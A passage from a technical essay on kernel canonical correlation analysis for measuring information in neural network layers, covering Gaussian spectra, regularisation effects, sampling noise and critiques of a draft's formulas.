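because averaging g(H) over the cases that share the same X does not change its covariance with a function of X. With rich enough kernels, V_XH is therefore the operator that takes a mean-zero function g(H) to its conditional mean E[g(H) | X], expressed in RKHS coordinates. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, analyse this conditional mean operator directly, without whitening. They keep the constant functions, which add one singular value of 1 at the top of the list. No kernel appears in the conditional mean, so changing the bandwidth σ changes none of the exact canonical correlations.

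The coordinates X and H of a point drawn uniformly from a disc give an example of such a spectrum. Their ordinary correlation is zero, but they are dependent because a large |X| restricts H to a small range. Rényi reports that Bártfai calculated the maximal correlation for this case as 1/3, which is the correlation between X² and −H². If the disc has radius 1, then given X = x, H is uniform between −√(1 − x²) and √(1 − x²), so the conditional mean of H²ᵏ is (1 − x²)ᵏ/(2k + 1). The conditional mean of any odd power of H is zero. The nonzero singular values are therefore 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on.

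The largest canonical correlation can reach 1 even when most of the variation is unrelated. Rényi points out that the maximal correlation is 1 whenever some nonconstant function of one variable equals a function of the other. For example, if two numbers always have the same sign but are otherwise independent, the sign is such a function, so their maximal correlation is 1 even though they share only one bit of information.

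There may also be no pair of functions that attains the supremum. Rényi's example is a point drawn uniformly from a region between two curves that meet at the origin, where both are tangent to the line y = x. The region is so thin near the origin that, for small t, the events X ≤ t and H ≤ t nearly coincide. The correlation between the two events' indicator functions approaches 1 as t shrinks, but no pair of functions has a correlation of exactly 1.

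### The Gaussian spectrum

For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the full spectrum has a simple form. The singular functions are the Hermite polynomials, which begin He₁(x) = x, He₂(x) = x² − 1 and He₃(x) = x³ − 3x. They come from the expansion

exp(tx − t²/2) = Σₖ Heₖ(x) tᵏ/k!.

The proof in *On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity* (2026) starts by writing H = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. Averaging over Z gives

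E[exp(tH − t²/2) | X] = exp(tρX − ρ²t²/2) = Σₖ ρᵏ Heₖ(X) tᵏ/k!.

Matching the powers of t shows that E[Heₖ(H) | X] = ρᵏ Heₖ(X). The Hermite polynomials, divided by √k!, form an orthonormal basis for the functions of finite variance, so the canonical correlations are |ρ|, |ρ|², |ρ|³ and so on. The first is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, as another of Rényi's postulates requires for normal variables.

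A single linear relation thus produces infinitely many modes. At ρ = 0.9 there are 21 canonical correlations above 0.1, and at ρ = 0.99 there are 229, although only one signal passes from X to H in both cases. With linear kernels, only the first mode appears. The number of large canonical correlations is therefore a poor estimate of the number of separate signals.

The expansion also gives the covariance of any other pair of functions. *Threshold Rounding and Bounded-Degree Boolean MAX 2-CSP* (2026) expresses E[f(X)g(H)] as the sum over k of ρᵏ times the product of the k-th Hermite coefficients of f and g. Functions with sharp steps have large coefficients at high k, where ρᵏ is small. For example, the signs of X and H have a correlation of only 0.71 at ρ = 0.9.

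According to *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025), the spectrum of nonlinear canonical correlations between Gaussian vectors consists of all the products of powers of the linear canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …. Suppose that X and H share two independent signals, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. The spectrum begins 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53, 0.5, so six polynomials of the first signal rank above the second signal. A pair of linear functions still attains the top correlation. *Tensorizing maximal correlations* (2010) states this result for Gaussian vectors in general and gives the maximal correlation as the norm of the whitened covariance matrix.

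### Why a deterministic layer gives only ones

As ρ approaches 1 in the Gaussian example, H approaches X and every canonical correlation approaches 1. The same limit holds for any deterministic layer H = ψ(X), including one that discards most of its input. For every function g of finite variance,

E[g(ψ(X))²] = ∫ g(ψ(x))² dP_X(x) = ∫ g(h)² dP_H(h) = E[g(H)²].

The middle step uses the change-of-variables formula. P_H is by definition the distribution of ψ(X), so averaging g(ψ(x))² over the inputs is the same as averaging g(h)² over the activations. For example, if a layer maps two of three equally common inputs to the same activations, those activations have probability 2/3 and get weight 2/3 in both averages.

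The operator that takes g to g(ψ(·)) therefore preserves the length of every function, so it is an isometry and all its singular values are 1. Renshaw-Whitman calls this the isometry obstruction. Restricting the functions to an RKHS does not avoid this obstruction if the whitening is exact. Since H = ψ(X), the conditional mean E[g(H) | X] is g(ψ(X)). With rich enough kernels, V_XH is the conditional mean operator, so every exact canonical correlation on the encoder side is 1.

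The restriction works for the unwhitened operator because that operator penalises functions with large norms. Whitening divides each function by its standard deviation instead of its norm, so the norm no longer matters. This makes the canonical correlations independent of the kernel, which is why they were attractive, but it also removes the penalty on rapidly varying functions.

The RKHS need not contain a function that reaches the correlation of 1. Let X be standard normal and let H = max(X, 0), the output of a single ReLU unit. Functions in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel are analytic, so none of them can equal H, which is constant for negative x and varies for positive x. But functions in the space can approximate H as closely as desired, with norms that grow without limit, and the singular value of V_XH is exactly 1.

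Only the number of canonical correlations equal to 1 can differ between layers. If H takes m distinct values, there are m − 1 independent mean-zero functions of H and hence m − 1 canonical correlations of 1. If H is continuous, there are infinitely many, even if the layer has only one unit and its input has 3,072 pixels. Mutual information is also infinite for most such layers. Rényi notes that Linfoot's information-based measure, √(1 − exp(−2I)), satisfies all seven postulates too. It equals 1 when the mutual information I is infinite.

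A less flexible kernel on X can give encoder correlations below 1, but these measure how well the chosen functions fit the layer and need not reflect how much information the layer discards. For example, with linear kernels and a standard normal X, the ReLU unit has a canonical correlation of 0.86, and a unit that outputs X³ has one of 0.77. The ReLU unit scores higher even though it loses information by giving the same output for half of all inputs, while X can be recovered exactly from X³.

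Renshaw-Whitman trained the draft's two small ReLU networks on the same regression task and reports that the encoder correlations fall more slowly in the wider network. The kernels were Gaussian, so the exact correlations are all 1 in both networks. The difference in decay must therefore come from the regularisation and the finite sample, and its interpretation depends on what regularised correlations computed from a finite sample measure.

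### Linear layers and the loss of scale

With linear kernels and a linear layer H = AX, the collapse takes a few lines of matrix algebra. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X. Then C_XH = ΣAᵀ and C_HH = AΣAᵀ, so the whitened matrix is

V_XH = Σ^½ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)^−½.

Multiplying it by its own transpose gives

V_XHᵀ V_XH = (AΣAᵀ)^−½ AΣAᵀ (AΣAᵀ)^−½.

If AΣAᵀ is invertible, the right-hand side is the identity. Otherwise, the inverse square root applies only to the directions in which H varies, and the right-hand side is the projection onto those directions. In both cases V_XH is a partial isometry, a matrix that preserves the length of some vectors and sends everything orthogonal to them to zero. Its nonzero singular values are therefore all 1 for any A. If Σ is invertible, the number of nonzero singular values is the rank of A.

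Renshaw-Whitman derives this formula for V_XH but does not evaluate its singular values. The draft uses the formula to compare two linear systems with five inputs, one with eight hidden units and one with four, and says the wider system's hidden state has rank 8. But the wider system's encoder is an 8 by 5 matrix, so the rank is at most 5. If both encoder matrices have full rank, V_XH has five singular values equal to 1 in the wider system and four in the narrower one.

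Rank doesn't measure how strongly the layer passes on each direction. The table compares three layers that receive two independent inputs of variance 1. One copies both inputs, one multiplies the second input by 0.001, and one removes the second input. The table also has a column for noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every activation.

| Layer | Unwhitened singular values | Canonical correlations | Canonical correlations with noise |
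|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| diag(1, 0.001) | 1, 0.001 | 1, 1 | 1.000, 0.100 |
| diag(1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.000, 0 |

Exact CCA gives diag(1, 0.001) the same score as the identity. The second correlation is 1 for any nonzero second weight, however small, and 0 when that weight is zero.

This result is defensible because, in exact arithmetic, the next layer could recover the input by multiplying the second unit by 1,000. Any measure that is unaffected by invertible linear recodings of H must also give both layers the same value, since diag(1, 0.001) is invertible. An analyst who wants a measure to stay the same when one unit is doubled must therefore accept that it also stays the same when that unit is shrunk a thousandfold. The noise column differs between the two layers only because the noise sets a scale below which a signal counts as lost.

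### Comparing one layer with the next

Suppose the next layer computes H₂ = Φ(H₁). If Φ is injective (it never maps two different activation vectors to the same output), then H₂ determines H₁, so every function of one is a function of the other. With rich enough kernels, the two layers have the same exact canonical correlations with X, Y and any other variable. A square, invertible weight matrix followed by tanh or leaky ReLU is injective, and so is a wider layer whose weight matrix has independent columns. Training can change such a layer greatly without changing its exact correlations.

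Renshaw-Whitman reaches a similar conclusion for deterministic layers but assumes only that two different functions of H₂ remain different after composition with Φ, which is too weak. Squaring a single activation satisfies this condition for a Gaussian kernel, because analytic functions that agree on all positive numbers agree everywhere. But squaring maps h and −h to the same value, so if H₁ is standard normal and Y is its sign, the canonical correlation with Y is 1 before squaring and 0 afterwards.

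On the encoder side, every remaining correlation is 1, even after a layer that merges inputs. For any deterministic network, a plot of exact encoder correlations against depth would therefore be flat, so a decline in a measured curve comes from the kernel, the regularisation or the sample.

### Noisy labels on the decoder side

The argument for the collapse holds only when one variable is a function of the other. A true label Y may not be a function of H, either because the labels contain errors or because the layer has merged inputs from different classes. The exact correlations between H and Y can then be below 1.

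With a label that takes the values 0 and 1, there is only one canonical correlation, since every function of Y is a constant plus a multiple of Y. Rényi shows that the function of H most correlated with Y is the conditional mean, which here is η(H) = P(Y = 1 | H). If a fraction p of the labels are 1, the canonical correlation is

ρ = sd(η(H)) / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose the two classes are equally common, the layer distinguishes them perfectly, and one label in ten is wrong. Then η(H) is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and ρ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Suppose a later layer gives the same activations for half of the examples in each class. For these examples η is 0.5, and ρ falls to 0.57. The correlation between H and Y cannot exceed the one between X and Y, because every function of H is also a function of X. In this example, label noise limits ρ to 0.8, and merging examples from the two classes lowers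 it further.

With more than two classes, there are several canonical correlations. For discrete variables, Huang, Xu and colleagues, in *An Information Theoretic Interpretation to Deep Neural Networks*, obtain them as the singular values of a matrix with entries

[P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)] / √(P(x)P(y)).

The same formula applies with H in place of X. A label with ten classes gives at most nine nonzero canonical correlations. If the classes are equally common, the layer identifies them perfectly, and one label in ten changes to a random other class, all nine correlations are 0.89. The modes are then not unique, because any rotation of them works equally well.

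Huang and colleagues also connect these modes to training. They consider a network whose last hidden layer has k units and feeds a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. If the input and the label are only weakly dependent, and the earlier layers can produce any function of the input, minimising the usual classification loss makes the k units span the top k canonical functions. They checked the case k = 1 on a random distribution with eight inputs and six labels, and the trained features matched the theory after 100,000 samples. The input and label are not weakly dependent in a task on which a network is highly accurate, so the result doesn't show that ordinary classifiers learn these functions.

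Like mutual information, an exact decoder correlation stays the same when an injective layer scrambles well-separated classes.

If Y is the network's own vector of output scores, it is a deterministic function of H, so with rich enough kernels the decoder correlations are also all 1. The correlations can be below 1 if Y is a class or word drawn at random from the output probabilities, because Y is then noisy given H. In a finite sample, however, a Gaussian kernel without regularisation gives correlations of 1 even for noisy labels, because each example usually has distinct activations and a flexible enough function can match every label.

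## Regularisation: what makes the spectrum estimable and what it adds

On a finite sample, kernel CCA with Gaussian kernels and no regularisation finds perfect correlations between any two variables, even independent ones. Pairing each of 400 images with the activations of a different, randomly chosen image would still give 399 canonical correlations of 1.

### Perfect correlations from any sample

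With N samples, kernel CCA uses only the scores f(x₁), …, f(x_N) of a function f and the scores g(h₁), …, g(h_N) of a function g. After centring, the scores of f can be any vector in the column space of K̃, and those of g any vector in the column space of L̃. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between these two spaces. Bach and Jordan observe that K and L are invertible if the kernels are Gaussian and the data points are distinct. Both spaces then consist of all vectors whose entries sum to zero. This space has N − 1 dimensions, so there are N − 1 canonical correlations, all equal to 1. *Sparse Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis via ℓ₁-regularization* (2017) likewise concludes that ordinary kernel CCA gives correlations of 1 even when the variables have no information in common.

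Bach and Jordan also explain the effect in terms of single data points. One function can separate a single image from all the others, and another can separate that image's activations from the rest. The two functions are perfectly correlated on the sample, but the correlation does not carry over to new images.

Less flexible kernels can fail in the same way. Kuss and Graepel (2003), in *The Geometry Of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis*, point out that two spaces must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than the sample size. If the spaces have p and q dimensions after centring, at least p + q − (N − 1) correlations equal 1. With linear kernels, 3,072 pixel values, 512 units and 3,300 images, at least 285 correlations equal 1 whatever the layer computes.

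### Chance correlations in many dimensions

A sample large enough to avoid this overlap can still give large correlations by chance. If p and q stay fixed while N grows, the squared sample correlations of independent data shrink in proportion to 1/N, as *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) shows. But if p = c₁N and q = c₂N grow along with the sample, and c₁ + c₂ is below 1, the correlations spread over a fixed interval. Wachter described their distribution in 1980. For independent Gaussian data, the largest sample correlation approaches

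√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)).

With N/4 dimensions on each side, both terms equal √3/4, so the largest sample correlation is about 0.87 even though every true correlation is zero. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* also simulates 500 samples with 100 dimensions on one side and 150 on the other. The histogram of the 100 sample correlations follows Wachter's law, which places them between about 0.12 and 0.86. The law does not require Gaussian data, and *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states it for independent entries with a bounded moment of order slightly above four.

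For independent vectors with 3,072 and 512 entries, the formula gives a top correlation of 0.73 with 10,000 samples and 0.32 with 60,000.

Chance correlations can also hide real ones. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors*, prove that a true correlation stands out from the noise only if its square exceeds

√( c₁c₂ / ((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)) ).

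With N/4 dimensions on each side, this threshold is a squared correlation of 1/3, so a true correlation below 0.58 produces a sample correlation of about 0.87, the same as if there were no correlation. Above the threshold, the sample correlation is too high. For example, a true correlation of 0.71 appears as 0.88. Bao and colleagues give the exact relation between the two, which can be inverted to recover the true value. They tested the theory on 5,000 samples with 500 and 1,000 dimensions, where the top squared correlation from noise is 0.50. True squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 appeared as about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54, while one of 0.16 could not be distinguished from noise.

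### A penalty on large norms

Whitening removed the penalty on functions with large norms, and regularisation restores part of it. The regularised problem is to maximise

Cov(f(X), g(H)) / √[ (Var f(X) + ε‖f‖²) (Var g(H) + ε‖g‖²) ],

where the regularisation parameter ε is a positive number. The singular values of the corresponding operator,

(C_XX + εI)^−½ C_XH (C_HH + εI)^−½,

are the regularised correlations. Kuss and Graepel trace the linear version to Vinod, who introduced it in 1976 as the "canonical ridge".

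The penalty sharply reduces the correlation between functions that single out one data point. Suppose 400 inputs lie so far apart that the kernel values between them are practically zero. The function k(xᵢ, ·) then equals 1 at xᵢ and practically 0 at the other inputs, so it has norm 1 and a variance of about 1/400 = 0.0025. If the activations lie equally far apart, the matching function on the other side has the same norm and variance, and without regularisation the two have a correlation of 1. With ε = 0.01, the correlation falls to 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. The same penalty would reduce the correlation by only 2% for a perfectly correlated pair of smooth functions with norm 1 and variance 0.5.

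### The algorithm

The full calculation for one layer has six steps.

1. Draw N inputs, run the network on them, and record the activations and the outputs or labels.
2. Choose a kernel for each variable, compute the Gram matrices K and L for the inputs and activations, and centre them to get K̃ and L̃.
3. Choose ε and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K̃ and L̃.
4. Form the matrix M = (K̃ + NεI)^−½ K̃^½ L̃^½ (L̃ + NεI)^−½ and compute its singular value decomposition. The singular values are the regularised correlations.
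5. Convert each left singular vector a into coefficients α = √N (K̃² + NεK̃)^−½ a, inverting only the nonzero eigenvalues. The function's scores on the sample are the entries of K̃α. Treat the right singular vectors in the same way, using L̃.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with H and Y for the decoder side.

To derive the matrix in step 4, write f as a weighted sum of centred feature vectors, with weights α. The variance of f is then (1/N) αᵀK̃²α and its squared norm is αᵀK̃α, so the penalised variance is (1/N) αᵀ(K̃² + NεK̃)α. Whitening with this quantity gives M. Each eigenvector of K̃ with eigenvalue g is scaled by √(g/(g + Nε)), which is less than 1. The same holds for L̃, so the singular values of M cannot exceed 1.

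Bach and Jordan avoid the square roots by replacing K̃² + NεK̃ with (K̃ + (Nε/2)I)², which differs from it only by a term in ε². Their matrix is

(K̃ + (Nε/2)I)⁻¹ K̃ L̃ (L̃ + (Nε/2)I)⁻¹,

and each side now contributes a factor g/(g + Nε/2). Fukumizu and colleagues note that their convergence results hold for this version too. The two versions nearly agree when g is much larger than Nε, but can differ severalfold when it is much smaller.

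Another variant penalises the coefficients, ‖α‖², instead of the function's norm. Kuss and Graepel report that the norm penalty often gave more strongly correlated features in their experiments. In *A kernel method for canonical correlation analysis*, Akaho found no significant difference between the two penalties but called for more realistic tests.

Renshaw-Whitman prints a matrix that does not give correlations at all. With δ for the constant added to each Gram matrix, it is

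(K̃ + δI)^−½ K̃ L̃ (L̃ + δI)^−½.

This formula has K̃ and L̃ in the middle where the square-root form has K̃^½ and L̃^½. If H is a copy of X and both have the same kernel, an eigenvalue g of K̃ gives the singular value g²/(g + δ), which has no upper limit and grows with the sample. As δ tends to zero, the matrix approaches K̃^½L̃^½, whose singular values are N times the unwhitened ones. Code that follows the printed formula would therefore plot approximately a rescaled unwhitened spectrum and label it as canonical correlations. Restoring the square roots and setting δ = Nε corrects the formula.

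### Computing cost

The number of operations in the eigendecompositions is proportional to N³. For N = 40,000 samples this is about 6 × 10¹³, and each Gram matrix takes up 12.8 gigabytes in double precision. Renshaw-Whitman suggests the Nyström approximation, which builds an approximate Gram matrix from the kernel values between all samples and m landmark points. This takes on the order of Nm² operations, or 10¹⁰ for m = 500.

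Bach and Jordan use incomplete Cholesky decomposition, which approximates K by GGᵀ, where G has N rows and only M columns. The algorithm adds one column at a time, choosing the data point with the largest remaining error, and never computes most of the entries of K. Regularisation makes the approximation safe because an eigenvalue below a thousandth of Nε/2 gets a factor below 0.001, so dropping it hardly changes the result. For the single-number signals in their application, the required M stayed constant as N grew. They warn that the eigenvalues of a Gaussian Gram matrix fall more slowly for vectors with many entries, which makes the method impractical in high dimensions. This limitation applies to images and the activations of hidden layers.

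Random features approximate the kernel function. The Gaussian kernel k(a, b) equals the average of 2 cos(wᵀa + θ) cos(wᵀb + θ) over random frequencies w, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, and uniformly random phases θ. Drawing D pairs (w, θ) turns each data point into a vector with D entries, and linear CCA on those vectors takes on the order of ND² operations. With fewer features than samples the calculation may run without ε, but by Wachter's law the largest correlation arising by chance should then be about 0.87 for D = N/4.

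### What epsilon changes

With linear kernels, regularisation has the same effect as adding noise to the data. Suppose Z and Z′ are noise vectors whose entries have variance 1, independent of each other and of the data. Then X + √ε Z has covariance C_XX + εI, H + √ε Z′ has covariance C_HH + εI, and their cross-covariance is still C_XH. The regularised correlations of X and H are therefore the exact correlations of their noisy versions. With other kernels, the noise is added to the scores instead of the raw data, and a function f gets noise of variance ε‖f‖². Functions that vary quickly have large norms, so they get the most noise.

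*Regularized Estimation of Information via High Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) analyses a perturbation of variance s² in an estimate of information. The perturbation can only lower the information, which gives a bias of order s². The sampling error is of order 1/(sN), so it grows as the perturbation shrinks. Balancing the two gives a variance proportional to N^−2/5, which is about six times smaller with a hundred times more data.

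The noise makes even a perfect layer appear to lose information. Let H = X, with the same kernel on both sides, and let λ be an eigenvalue of the covariance operator C_XX, which the algorithm estimates as g/N. The exact correlation is 1 for every mode. The regularised correlation is

√(λ/(λ + ε)) · √(λ/(λ + ε)) = λ/(λ + ε).

The table evaluates this formula for four kernel eigenvalues and compares it with Bach and Jordan's version and with the matrix that Renshaw-Whitman prints.

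| Kernel eigenvalue λ | Exact | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Bach and Jordan, ε = 0.01 | Renshaw-Whitman's printed matrix, N = 400, δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The copy loses no information, yet its spectrum falls from 0.98 to 0.09 at ε = 0.01. The decline comes from the kernel and the distribution of the images. An analyst who saw the same curve for a hidden layer could easily conclude that the layer keeps a few features and discards the rest.

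A related bound applies to every layer. By Baker's factorisation, the regularised operator is V_XH multiplied by a shrinkage factor on each side, and all three operators have norm at most 1. The j-th regularised correlation is therefore at most √(λⱼ/(λⱼ + ε)), where λⱼ is the j-th largest eigenvalue of C_XX. The same bound holds with the eigenvalues of C_HH. With a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 1/ε of them exceed ε. At ε = 0.01, a network of any size therefore has at most 100 regularised correlations above 0.71.

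The same doubt applies to the slower decay that Renshaw-Whitman found in the wider of two ReLU networks. The wider layer's spectrum could decay more slowly merely because its activations have more kernel eigenvalues above ε. Plotting the bounds for both layers next to their measured spectra would show how much of the difference this could explain.

Regularisation also brings back the dependence on scale that whitening removed. For the linear layer diag(1, 0.001), setting ε = 0.0001 changes the exact correlations of 1 and 1 to 1.00 and 0.10, the same values that noise of standard deviation 0.01 on the activations gave. Multiplying the second unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the second correlation to 0.71, and a factor of 100 raises it to 0.995. Dividing every unit by its standard deviation first avoids this, but a unit with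 a barely measurable signal then counts as much as any other.

### Kernel width

The bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel does not affect the exact correlations, but it does affect the regularised ones, which depend on how large the eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix are relative to Nε. When σ is very large, these eigenvalues fall well below Nε and the regularised correlations approach zero.

A very small σ makes both Gram matrices close to the identity. After centring, all N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues equal 1, and every regularised correlation is 1/(1 + Nε), whatever the data. For 400 samples this is 0.20 at ε = 0.01 and 0.71 at ε = 0.001. A long flat stretch in the spectrum at this value suggests that the kernel is too narrow.

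Setting σ to the median distance between samples avoids the extreme cases but can produce a similar spectrum in high dimensions, where random points tend to be nearly the same distance apart. If all distances equal σ, every kernel value between different points is exp(−½) = 0.61, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the centred kernel matrix are all 0.39. With 400 samples and ε = 0.001, two independent variables of this kind have 399 regularised correlations of 0.50.

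Bach and Jordan used σ = 1 and ε = 0.02 for up to 1,000 samples, and σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.002 for larger samples. They chose these settings for scalar signals with variance 1, so there is no reason to expect them to suit a layer with hundreds of units. They also suggested adjusting ε to keep the number of retained eigenvalues constant, which would make spectra at different bandwidths easier to compare.

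### Held-out correlations

One can check for overfitting by estimating the functions on one part of the data and computing their ordinary correlation on the rest. The score of a new input is the sum of its centred kernel values with the training inputs, weighted by the coefficients α. No pair of functions can have a true correlation above the maximal correlation, so the held-out value is a conservative estimate of the maximal correlation, apart from sampling error in the test set. Kuss and Graepel report that regularised solutions often gave higher correlations on new data than unregularised ones.

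Akaho set all parameters by hand and left cross-validation for later work. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (2017) describes how to choose ε by cross-validation. For each candidate value of ε, the analyst divides the data into folds, estimates the functions on all but one fold, measures the correlation on the remaining fold, and averages over folds and over repeated random divisions. The analyst then keeps the value with the highest average. In an example with 60 observations and 70 variables in one of the two sets, five-fold cross-validation repeated 50 times selected ε = 0.09.

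This choice of ε suits prediction better than it suits comparing layers, because cross-validation may select a different ε for each layer, which would put the regularised spectra on different scales. On the encoder side, where every true correlation is 1, the best ε depends on how easily the kernel can fit the layer at the given sample size. For a perfect copy, cross-validation cannot be used to choose ε, because the two functions in each pair are identical and their held-out correlation is 1 for every ε.

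The copy also shows why an analyst should report both the regularised value and the ordinary correlation. At ε = 0.01, its mode with λ = 0.001 has a regularised value of 0.09 but an ordinary correlation of 1, and the penalty alone causes the gap. If the ordinary correlation on held-out data is also low, the two functions do not match.

### The noise floor

The permutation test for COCO also works here. Recomputing M after each shuffle gives the spectrum expected when there is no dependence. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns of L̃ together, so the eigenvalues of both Gram matrices stay the same. An analyst who tuned ε on the paired data must retune it for every shuffle, because otherwise only the real pairing benefits from the tuning.

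The average over all shuffles has a simple formula for the sum of the squared regularised correlations. Let d_X be the sum of g/(g + Nε) over the eigenvalues g of K̃, and let d_H be the same sum for L̃. These sums measure how many dimensions remain effective after shrinkage. The sum of squares for the actual data is tr(AB), where A = K̃(K̃ + NεI)⁻¹ and B = L̃(L̃ + NεI)⁻¹. Averaging B over all reorderings leaves a multiple of the centring matrix P with the same trace, (d_H/(N − 1))P, so the average sum of squares is

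d_X d_H / (N − 1).

With 400 samples and 50 effective dimensions on each side, the squared correlations for shuffled data sum to 6.3 on average. For linear kernels without regularisation and N/4 dimensions on each side, the formula gives a mean squared correlation of about 1/4, which agrees with Wachter's law. Reducing ε raises both d_X and d_H, and so raises the noise floor along with the measured spectrum.

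Shuffling the data destroys every dependence between the two sets of variables, so if the first correlation is real, the second correlation of shuffled data is not quite the right baseline for the second observed one. For linear CCA on Gaussian data, *Approximate null distribution of the largest root in multivariate analysis* (2010) gives a conservative test that avoids this problem. If only s true correlations are nonzero, the next sample correlation tends to be smaller than the largest sample correlation between two independent sets of variables, one of which has s fewer variables than in the original problem. An analyst can therefore test it against the known distribution of that largest correlation. In the paper's example, permutation tests supported the same conclusions.

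Rejecting independence on the encoder side of a deterministic layer is uninformative, but the noise floor still shows how many modes the sample can resolve. On the decoder side, with true labels, the test also checks whether the layer holds any information about the label.

### Convergence as the sample grows

Fukumizu and colleagues prove convergence by dividing the error into two parts. The first is the difference between the sample operator and the regularised operator of the full distribution. It is at most of order ε^−3/2 N^−½, so it vanishes if ε tends to zero more slowly than N^−1/3. The second is the difference between the regularised operator and V_XH, which vanishes as ε tends to zero, provided V_XH is compact. The proof gives no rate for this second part, so an analyst can't use it to work out how many samples are enough.

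The N^−1/3 condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The paper that proves it also reports a simulation in which the points of X and H lie on circles whose radii depend on each other, so the best functions are known Gaussians. The simulation used ε = 0.001 N^−a, with values of a from 0.1 to 0.8 and samples of 10 to 1,000 points, and averaged the error over 30 datasets. The error fell fastest at a = 0.6, where ε decreases faster than the theorem allows. Leurgans and colleagues showed in 1993 that decreasing ε more slowly than N^−½ is enough for a weaker kind of convergence, in which the estimated function only has to become perfectly correlated with the true one.

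*Optimal Rates for Regularized Conditional Mean Embedding Learning* (2022) derives sharper rates for the conditional mean operator, a close relative of the whitened operator. The rate is N^(−β/(β+p)), where β measures how smooth the conditional mean operator is relative to the kernel and p is smaller the faster the kernel eigenvalues decay. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so in the smoother cases no method can do better. This regularised regression whitens only the X side, so the rate does not apply directly to canonical correlations.

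The convergence theorem gives no guarantee on the encoder side, where V_XH is usually not compact. Fukumizu and colleagues show how convergence fails when H is an exact copy of X. For every positive ε, some kernel eigenvalues are far smaller than ε, so some regularised correlations are close to 0 while the exact ones are all 1. The largest error therefore stays at 1 however small ε becomes.

If ε stays fixed, the first part of the error shrinks like N^−½, and the estimate converges to the regularised spectrum of the full distribution. Bach and Jordan state this consistency for the first regularised correlation. The encoder spectrum is thus a well-defined property of the layer, the data, the kernels and ε together, and readers need all four to interpret a published spectrum.

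### Gaps between modes

An accurate spectrum does not guarantee accurate modes. If two correlations are nearly equal, a small sampling error can rotate their functions a long way. The Davis-Kahan theorem bounds the angle between an estimated singular function and the true one by a constant times

(error in the operator) / (gap to the nearest other singular value).

For example, suppose the true operator has correlations 0.80 and 0.75, and sampling error adds 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries of its matrix. The estimated correlations are 0.83 and 0.72, each off by about 0.03, but the estimated modes are rotated 32 degrees from the true ones. If the second correlation is 0.30 instead, the same error rotates the modes by only 6 degrees.

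Renshaw-Whitman's draft applies the theorem to kernel CCA, but its bound departs from the theorem in two ways. First, it has the error of the unwhitened operator in the numerator and the gap between canonical correlations in the denominator. The numerator should be the error of the whitened operator, which by the bound of Fukumizu and colleagues can be larger by a factor of order ε^−3/2, or 1,000 at ε = 0.01. This is a worst case, but the draft's bound omits the factor. Second, the draft counts only the gap to the next smaller correlation, although a slightly larger correlation disturbs a mode just as much as a slightly smaller one.

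The draft's rule of thumb is that resolving the top k modes takes N ≫ k²/gap² samples, which means N ≫ 40,000 for k = 10 and a gap of 0.05. The dependence on the gap follows from an error of order N^−½, but the draft does not derive the factor k². Because all correlations lie between 0 and 1, the smallest of k successive gaps is at most 1/k, so the rule requires N ≫ k⁴. The draft's experiment with two ReLU networks used 400 samples, which under this rule is too few to resolve even five individual modes, since that would require N ≫ 625.

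On the encoder side, the only gaps between correlations are those that regularisation creates. In the copy example, the first two modes have regularised correlations of 0.980 and 0.909 at ε = 0.01, a gap of 0.071. At ε = 0.001 the gap shrinks to 0.008, and 1/gap² rises from about 200 to about 16,000. A smaller ε brings the spectrum closer to its exact values but makes the individual modes much harder to identify. When the gaps are small, Renshaw-Whitman recommends relying on aggregate properties, such as the total of the spectrum. The space spanned by the top k functions is another, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the k-th correlation and the next.

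## From a spectrum to an amount of information

Comparing two layers usually requires reducing each spectrum to a single number. The usual choices are the largest canonical correlation ρ₁, the number of correlations above some threshold, the sum of the squared correlations, and the log formula, −½ Σᵢ log(1 − ρᵢ²). Each relates to mutual information differently, and none equals it in general. The relations below concern exact correlations; regularisation comes at the end.

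### The largest correlation and threshold counts

For jointly Gaussian vectors and linear kernels, the largest correlation bounds the mutual information on both sides. Bach and Jordan prove that

−½ log(1 − ρ₁²) ≤ I(X;H) ≤ −(p/2) log(1 − ρ₁²),

where p is the number of dimensions of the smaller side. The lower bound is the most information that any weighted sum of the entries of X can share with any weighted sum of the entries of H. If two-dimensional X and H have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the bounds are 0.83 and 1.66 nats, and the mutual information is 0.97 nats.

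The lower bound does not hold for other distributions. Suppose Y marks a class containing one input in a thousand, and the layer identifies this class perfectly. The canonical correlation between H and Y is then 1, but their mutual information is only the entropy of the label, 0.008 nats.

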